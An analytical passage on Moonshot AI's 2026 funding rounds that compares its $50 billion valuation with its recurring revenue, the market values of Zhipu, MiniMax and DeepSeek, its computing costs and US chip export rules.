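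In February, five months before K3, Cheng already described a scramble for Moonshot shares in which clients of several investment firms had been pressing their fund managers to take part since the second half of 2025. Investors who had missed one instalment paid for the next at a valuation above $10 billion (misprinted in the article as $100 billion). Cathay Capital, one of the possible newcomers, had said in May 2025 that it did not invest in general-purpose models.

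Cheng attributed the scramble largely to Zhipu and MiniMax, whose market values had risen to four or five times their value at listing. After seeing those gains, investors wanted shares in the next company likely to list. But in December Moonshot had ruled out a quick listing, as Caixin Global (2026) reported.

Moonshot's valuation kept pace with Zhipu's. In February it was 34 percent of Zhipu's market value, which CnTechPost put at $29 billion. In May it was 38 percent of about $53 billion. In June Moonshot sought a valuation of $30 billion, again 38 percent of Zhipu's value, which had reached $80 billion according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). This is consistent with investors using Zhipu as a benchmark, but there are only three comparisons, and growing demand for Chinese models may explain some of the increase in both companies' values.

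Moonshot's business was improving in those months too. It released K2.5 in January and K2.6 in April. After it launched Kimi Claw, an agent built on K2.5, one month's sales exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. ARR tripled between March and June. So the valuation increase before K3 was not entirely due to investors chasing a listing, although the 58 percent step-up in June came without a new flagship model.

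Huang Lichong attributed July's demand to both real improvement and a rush to invest, but did not estimate how much each had contributed. In October he told the newspaper, in remarks carried by 金融界, that money had reached Moonshot faster than anyone could normally check whether a valuation was justified. He took the size of the first round as proof that institutions were competing to take part, and he linked that demand to K3.

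Huang also explained why a rush might end. He said buyers paid extra when Hong Kong had few Chinese model companies to invest in, but by October they had more choice. He thought a lead in model rankings would not support a high valuation in 2027 because the rankings change too quickly. If he is right, the part of the price based on K3's ranking could disappear before Moonshot lists.

Kimi K3 and the expected listing probably strengthened each other's effect on the second round. KrASIA reported that buyers wanted shares before the listing, which some of them expected within six to eight months. K3's strength made a listing more plausible, and an early listing would set a public price for the shares before a rival could overtake K3. Moonshot also had a reason to list soon, because Zhipu's early shareholders could sell from January 2027, which could push down share prices across the industry.

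DeepSeek's valuation may have influenced the $50 billion figure. 澎湃新闻 noted that $50 billion is about 339 billion yuan, and disclosures by several Chinese companies with indirect stakes in DeepSeek had valued DeepSeek at 325 billion to 350 billion yuan. In June, Moonshot had sought about three fifths of DeepSeek's valuation, but five days after K3's release it was reportedly aiming to match it.

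## Revenue, rivals' share prices and whether they supported $50 billion

When Moonshot began seeking a $50 billion valuation in late July 2026, the figure was 167 times its last reported annual recurring revenue (ARR). Sales then grew so fast that by August the multiple was at most 50. Over roughly the same period, the share prices of Moonshot's two listed Chinese rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell. After investors had agreed to the valuation, it therefore looked more reasonable relative to Moonshot's revenue but less reasonable relative to its rivals' valuations.

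### ARR from March to December

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (ARR) passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that it passed $200 million in April, while Chinese newspapers say May. Fortune (2026) traced the $200 million figure to a statement from Moonshot's financial adviser. At the end of June, 上海证券报 reported that ARR had reached $300 million by the middle of the month.

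In September, *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had told investors its ARR passed $1 billion in August and that it aimed for $2 billion by the end of the year.

The table divides the pre-money valuation at each point by ARR. Nobody has reported whether March's $18 billion included new money.

| Date | ARR | Valuation | Multiple of ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
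| March | $100 million | $18 billion (sought) | 180 |
| April or May | $200 million | $18 billion (Meituan-led round) | 90 |
| June | $300 million | $31.5 billion (first round) | 105 |
| Late July | $300 million (latest known) | $50 billion (second round, asked) | 167 |
| August | over $1 billion | $50 billion | under 50 |
| December | $2 billion (target) | $50 billion | 25 |

Investors in the first July round paid nearly the same multiple of ARR as those in the previous round. The price per share rose 58 percent between those rounds and ARR rose about 50 percent, so revenue growth can account for most of the increase. Revenue growth cannot account for most of the further increase in the second July round unless investors were counting on sales that nobody had yet measured.

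By 29 July, one person had told Bloomberg that daily sales were at least six times their level before Kimi K3, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. Six times June's annual recurring revenue (ARR) would be $1.8 billion, and $50 billion would be only 28 times that. But ARR in August was just "over $1 billion". Some of the people who rushed to try K3 may have stopped paying. Annual subscriptions may also have inflated daily sales, because a year's payment counts in full on the day of sale but adds only a twelfth of itself to monthly recurring revenue. Moonshot also stopped selling new subscriptions three days after the launch.

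Investors who signed late may have had better information. A Bloomberg report on 12 September gave August's ARR and described the round as still under way.

Higher prices produced part of the growth. If every customer had switched from K2.6 to K3, which costs nearly four times as much, and all revenue came from generated text, a sixfold rise in sales would have required only 1.6 times as many tokens. Many customers presumably stayed on cheaper models, so usage probably grew more. 上海证券报 found that Moonshot had already raised its price for input text by about 60 percent before K3, from 4 yuan per million tokens for K2 to 6.5 yuan for K2.7 Code, while revenue tripled.

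Customers kept buying from Moonshot at higher prices, which is a good sign because its Chinese rivals charge less. Moonshot charges $15 per million generated tokens for K3, while Zhipu charges $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek charges $0.87 for V4, according to Fortune. K3 is still cheap for companies that would otherwise use the best American models, since Anthropic's Claude Fable costs $50.

The $2 billion for December is a target that Moonshot gave investors while it was raising money. Reaching it requires growth of about 19 percent a month from August, far below the roughly 80 percent a month between June and August. This is plausible if Moonshot can find the computing power to serve the extra customers.

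### The 2025 accounts that belonged to a robot maker

On 5 August, 凤凰网 published an incorrect figure that would make Moonshot look much safer. The article said Moonshot's prospectus showed 2025 revenue of 1.699 billion yuan (about $250 million) and a net profit of 278 million yuan. It also gave a revenue forecast of 1.052 billion to 1.128 billion yuan for the first half of 2026.

Moonshot had not published a prospectus. The figures are Unitree's, a Hangzhou robot maker that listed in Shanghai two weeks later. Its listing announcement gives 2025 revenue of 1.699 billion yuan and a profit of 278 million yuan. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) had reported both numbers at the start of June, from Unitree's prospectus.

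The forecast also matches the one in 财联社's *宇树科技：预计2026年1-6月营业收入10.52亿元至11.28亿元* (2026), including the predicted growth of 35.62 to 45.41 percent. 凤凰网 had carried that article on its own technology pages on 31 July, so someone may have confused two companies that were both preparing to list.

The 2025 figure would be hard to believe even without the match. In February, TechNode (2026) reported that Moonshot's K2.5 model had earned more in 20 days than the whole company did in 2025. If Moonshot had taken in $250 million in 2025, K2.5 would have had to earn more than that in those 20 days, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year, but the company's ARR in early March was about $100 million.

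At $100 million a year, 20 days of sales come to $5.5 million. That is not a reliable ceiling for 2025 revenue, because the 20 days may have included annual subscriptions and large prepaid orders. No reliable total for 2025 has been published, but revenue that year was probably a small fraction of $250 million.

### What ARR leaves out

钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* points out that ARR can mean either revenue from contracts and subscriptions that renew, or an annualized run rate, which multiplies revenue from the latest month or an even shorter period up to a full year. For a company that sells by the token, a run rate based on one unusually good week can overstate annual revenue. Nobody has reported which method Moonshot uses.

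Moonshot's recorded revenue for 2026 will be much lower than its December ARR. If ARR rises evenly from $1 billion in August to $2 billion in December, sales in those five months will come to about $625 million. Moonshot probably took in less than $100 million in the first half of the year and perhaps $50 million in July, which would bring the year's total to about $750 million. A $50 billion valuation would be 67 times that. If ARR stays at $1 billion instead, the total would be about $550 million and the multiple about 90.

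#### Computing costs

Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, estimated that Chinese model companies have gross margins of 20 to 40 percent, according to Nie's article on the first round's closing. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for computing power and the other direct costs of the service. At those margins, sales of $1 billion a year would leave $200 million to $400 million for research, staff and training new models. The $50 billion valuation would be 125 to 250 times that amount.

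Moonshot may do better, because Xiong's estimate was for models priced at 10 to 20 percent of their foreign equivalents, and K3's price is 30 percent of Claude Fable's. But K3 is unusually large, which tends to make each answer more expensive to produce.

Zhipu's public accounts show that its gross margin fell from about 56 percent to 41 percent in 2025. Revenue rose 131.8 percent to 724 million yuan, but gross profit rose only 68.7 percent to 297 million, according to National Business Daily. Revenue from models that Zhipu runs in the cloud, which is also Moonshot's main business, nearly quadrupled that year, while sales of models installed on customers' own machines only doubled.

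Training is an additional cost, and companies have to pay it before the new model earns anything. According to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026), MiniMax lost $251 million in 2025 after adjustments, about the same as the $253 million it spent on research and development. The rest of its business therefore roughly broke even. Zhipu expects to spend the HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) it raised in a July share sale within 18 months, according to 虎嗅's *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* (2026). If Moonshot spent at the same pace, the $3.5 billion from its first round would last about 16 months.

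Moonshot had only about 300 full-time employees at the end of July. That keeps its payroll small, but 钛媒体 expects much of each funding round to be spent on computing power. It argues that the business will be self-sustaining only when the profit from one model can pay for the next.

#### Cloud partners' shares

In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was discussing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would run K3 for their own customers and pay Moonshot up to 30 percent of the related revenue. Such deals would make ARR harder to interpret. If a customer paid Microsoft $100 to use K3, Moonshot would receive at most $30 but have no computing costs. If the customer paid Moonshot directly, Moonshot would keep $20 to $40 at UBS's margins.

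Profit is about the same in both cases, but revenue differs. If Moonshot counts only its share, a shift of customers to the big cloud companies would make growth look worse than it is. If it counts everything the customer pays, ARR would include $70 that Moonshot never receives.

#### Customers who leave

Kimi has lost users quickly before. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Kimi's consumer business suffered almost at once, and Moonshot sharply cut the heavy advertising it had used to attract users, according to 钛媒体. Those users mostly paid nothing, but developers who pay by the token can leave just as easily, often by changing a few lines of code. ARR does not show how many customers who paid in June were still paying in August.

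Larger customers may be steadier. In March, CnTechPost reported that some had offered spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars for priority access to computing power. Those commitments are substantial next to an ARR of $100 million. But they were made when computing power was short, and a customer who commits to avoid a queue has less reason to renew once the queue is gone.

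Foreign customers matter most here. More than 70 percent of new users after K3's launch came from outside China, according to Sacra. They can choose American models instead. Huang Lichong, the investment executive quoted by 金融界, said Moonshot would have to explain in 2027 why overseas developers keep paying and why businesses don't switch.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

The only public figures against which private investors could check Moonshot's price were the market values of Zhipu and MiniMax. These moved so much in 2026 that whether they supported $50 billion depends on the week. The table takes its figures from CnTechPost, National Business Daily, TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026), 券商中国's *暴力拉升，大涨36.89%，港股龙头两大动作曝光* (2026) and 金融界, converted at about 7.84 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar.

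| Date | Zhipu | MiniMax | Moonshot | Moonshot as a share of Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | HK$414bn ($53bn) | HK$251.7bn ($32bn) | $20bn | 38% |
| 22 June | HK$1,070bn ($137bn) | HK$193.4bn ($25bn) | $31.5bn | 23% |
| 17 July | HK$515.4bn ($66bn) | HK$75.4bn ($9.6bn) | $31.5bn | 48% |
| 21 July | HK$567.6bn ($72bn) | – | $50bn (asked) | 69% |
| 8 October | HK$313.5bn ($40bn) | HK$73bn ($9.3bn) | $50bn | 125% |

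The first round looked cheap compared with Zhipu's value in late June. Less than a month later, Zhipu had lost about half its value and Moonshot was asking for a valuation 59 percent higher. If investors had kept valuing Moonshot at 38 percent of Zhipu, roughly as they did from February to early June, Moonshot would have been worth $27 billion on 21 July and $15 billion on 8 October.

K3 caused some of that divergence. On 17 July, the first trading day after its release, Zhipu's shares fell 28 percent and MiniMax's fell 16 percent. K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 compete for the same customers, so investors had reason to value Moonshot more highly and Zhipu less. On that view, Zhipu's fall supports Moonshot's price. But a rival's release could reduce Moonshot's value just as suddenly.

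In 虎嗅's view, K3 was only the trigger, and investors already doubted whether Zhipu could keep growing fast enough. Zhipu's share price fell another 20 percent on 20 July, then rose 37 percent the next day after reports that it was building a very large data center with only Chinese chips. A valuation of Moonshot based on Zhipu's share price could therefore have risen by about a third in a day.

金融界 reported that by 8 October Zhipu's market value had fallen 75 percent from its June peak and MiniMax's 81 percent from its March peak. It put Zhipu's peak at HK$1.27 trillion, but a figure of HK$1.07 trillion was reported that evening, which would make the fall 71 percent.

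Nearly all of MiniMax's decline had happened by 17 July, and its shares lost only 3 percent more by 8 October, so Moonshot's second-round investors knew how badly MiniMax's shareholders had fared when they agreed to $50 billion. Zhipu's shares, by contrast, fell another 39 percent after 17 July. Some of this was a general decline, since Hong Kong's main technology index closed on 8 October at its lowest level in two years. Moonshot's valuation stayed at $50 billion because a private valuation doesn't move with the market between rounds.

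#### The comparison by revenue

Market values alone don't account for how much each company sells. On 20 July, Huxiu calculated that Zhipu was valued at about 53 times its ARR, OpenAI at 34 times and Anthropic at 16 times. Moonshot was seeking a valuation of 167 times the latest ARR reported at the time, but its August ARR figure lowered that multiple to below 50.

Zhipu's multiple is weaker evidence than it looks because it assumes an ARR of $1 billion, which 虎嗅 itself describes as an unconfirmed market rumor. Zhipu's API business had an ARR of $250 million at the end of March, and on that figure the multiple would have been over 200.

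Forecast revenue gives a firmer comparison. The broker SDIC Securities International expects Zhipu to take in 4.2 billion yuan in 2026, or about $620 million, and to lose 3.7 billion yuan after adjustments, according to 券商中国. Zhipu's value on 8 October was about 65 times that forecast revenue, down from nearly 120 times in July. Moonshot's $50 billion is about 67 times the $750 million it might take in if it meets its December target, and about 90 times its revenue if ARR stops growing. Relative to revenue, $50 billion was therefore close to the October market price of a similar Chinese company, provided Moonshot's growth continued.

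Moonshot's valuation looks less favorable when compared with those of the American companies. To be worth $50 billion, Moonshot would have needed an ARR of about $1.5 billion at OpenAI's July multiple, or about $3.1 billion at Anthropic's. Moonshot was growing from a much smaller base, which normally earns a higher multiple, but the American companies had larger businesses and easier access to chips. Anthropic has since gone public and ended its first day of trading, 19 November, worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Public investors were therefore still paying a great deal for a leading model company after Zhipu's fall.

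### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, whose June round was the largest by any Chinese model company, is the closest to Moonshot in valuation. It was valued at roughly $48 billion to $52 billion, according to July disclosures reported by 澎湃新闻.

This is weak evidence of whether either company is worth $50 billion. Both valuations come from private rounds in which the keenest investors set the price, and many of those investors would have looked at both companies. DeepSeek has also published no revenue figure from which to calculate a multiple. Tian Feng, a researcher quoted by Nie, argues that investors are drawn to DeepSeek for its long-term strategic value and to Moonshot for its potential to grow quickly.

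By October, DeepSeek was reportedly seeking over 80 billion yuan more, about $12 billion. PostToday (2026), a Thai summary of Bloomberg's reporting, names Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the expected main investors and says DeepSeek is also heading for a stock market listing. If that round succeeds at a higher valuation, Moonshot's $50 billion valuation will look less unusual. The round would also give Moonshot's strongest domestic competitor over three times as much money as Moonshot raised in its first July round.

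### Why scarcity raised prices and how it fades

During the first half of 2026, only two Chinese companies that mainly develop large models traded on the Hong Kong exchange, and only some of their shares were for sale because early holders had agreed not to sell for a time. Pan Helin, an economist interviewed by National Business Daily, named the small number of tradable shares as the first reason for Zhipu's rise. He also said investors expected mainland Chinese buyers after Zhipu joined a major index and the trading link with the mainland.

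For example, a hypothetical company has 100 million shares, of which only 5 million trade. The funds most determined to own it bid the price up to HK$1,000, valuing the company at HK$100 billion, although less than HK$5 billion of shares may have changed hands. Six months later, early investors become free to sell another 40 million shares. The determined funds can't buy them all, so the price has to fall until more cautious investors are willing to buy. If that happens at HK$400, the market value drops to HK$40 billion without any change in the business.

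The first restrictions on selling Zhipu and MiniMax shares expired in July. Zhipu also issued new shares that month, and a larger block of its existing shares becomes free for sale in January 2027. K3 came out within weeks of July's extra supply, so nobody can say how much of the decline each caused.

New listings would add to the supply of AI shares. Kling AI, Kuaishou's video business, plans to file for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2027 and raise at least $1 billion, according to 金融界. The model developer 01.AI also aims to list in 2027. Investors who want a fast-growing Chinese technology company can also look outside AI models. Unitree sold its shares in August at 36 times its 2025 revenue. That price is high, but Unitree has audited accounts and makes a profit.

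Moonshot's listing will reduce the scarcity it hoped to benefit from. Its private shares were scarce in the summer partly because investors had no other way to buy into the company, and that will change on the first day of trading. Huang expects a premium to remain for companies with customers around the world and a realistic path to lasting profit, and he thinks Moonshot can compete for that premium.

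### Selling a model that anyone can download

Dina wrote in July that it was proving hard to make money from open-weight AI. Once Moonshot released K3's parameters, other companies could run the model and sell access to it. Together AI, an American cloud company, agreed with Moonshot to do so from its own US data centers, and another, DigitalOcean, set up K3 on its own choice of chips, according to 钛媒体.

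These hosts did not pay to train K3. Suppose it costs Moonshot $9 to generate a million tokens that it sells for $15, a margin of 40 percent. A host with the same running costs could charge $11 and still make $2. Moonshot could match that price but would have little left to train the next model.

The license gives Moonshot some protection. A company that sells access to K3 must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. 杨 describes the $20 million as revenue of the company that hosts K3 commercially, whereas 钛媒体 counts the total revenue of the host and its affiliates. Under 钛媒体's reading, every large cloud company that sells access to K3 would need an agreement from the first day. Under either reading, smaller hosts could undercut Moonshot without one.

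Revenue from such agreements would cost Moonshot almost nothing to earn, but the company would need a lot of it. If Moonshot took 30 percent of hosts' sales, they would have to sell $3.3 billion of K3 a year for it to receive $1 billion.

Releasing models for free also publicizes them. Fortune reported that the American coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler tasks to K2.6. Zhang Lei, a partner at the investment firm 艾想资本, defended the valuation to Nie by saying that Moonshot has higher revenue and lower costs than competitors in a global market. Moonshot does have higher revenue than some Chinese rivals, but less than OpenAI or Anthropic. It has not published the figures needed to check the claim about costs.

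### A shortage of computing power

Moonshot turned away new subscribers in July because it had run out of capacity. To double ARR between August and December, it must raise prices again, use less computing power per request or get many more chips.

Moonshot can use a cluster of about 20,000 of Alibaba's Nvidia chips under an agreement Bloomberg reported by early August, according to 凤凰网. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, which is not a reported price, the cluster would cost about $350 million a year. This is about a third of August's ARR, so the cluster is large for a company of Moonshot's size. Moonshot would also have to divide it between serving customers and training its next model.

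Alibaba designs chips that can run K3, which gives Moonshot a second source if Nvidia's become harder to get. Switching chips is easier for running a finished model than for training a new one, so Alibaba's chips help more with serving customers than with developing K3's successor. Using them also makes Moonshot more dependent on Alibaba, an investor whose Qwen models compete with Kimi.

### American accusations and the chip rule

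Moonshot did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the White House official's accusations that it had used restricted Nvidia chips and copied from rivals' models. According to the headline of 林's article on its enterprise business, however, the company has given a first response to questions about copying. The published reports do not establish whether the accusations are true.

The accusations of copying can affect the price even if they are false. The deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google would depend on the American government tolerating them, and some foreign businesses may avoid a supplier that could face sanctions. If Moonshot did rely on copying and American companies get better at preventing it, its next model could cost more to develop. Most second-round investors could at least have known of the accusations before they had to pay.

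Those investors had less warning of a US rule that took effect on 19 November, six weeks after Bloomberg reported the round complete. The rule requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that give Chinese companies significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad because they could not import them.

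If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is the worst case, since the American government may grant some licenses and Moonshot may find more chips in China. The reports do not give the location of the Alibaba cluster's chips, so it is unclear whether the rule affects the cluster.

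At the previous pace, K3's successor could have appeared around January 2027, shortly before the planned listing. A six-month delay would push it to the summer. Moonshot would have to go public relying on a model released in July 2026, in a market where Zhipu lost its lead in coding within a month of releasing GLM-5.2.
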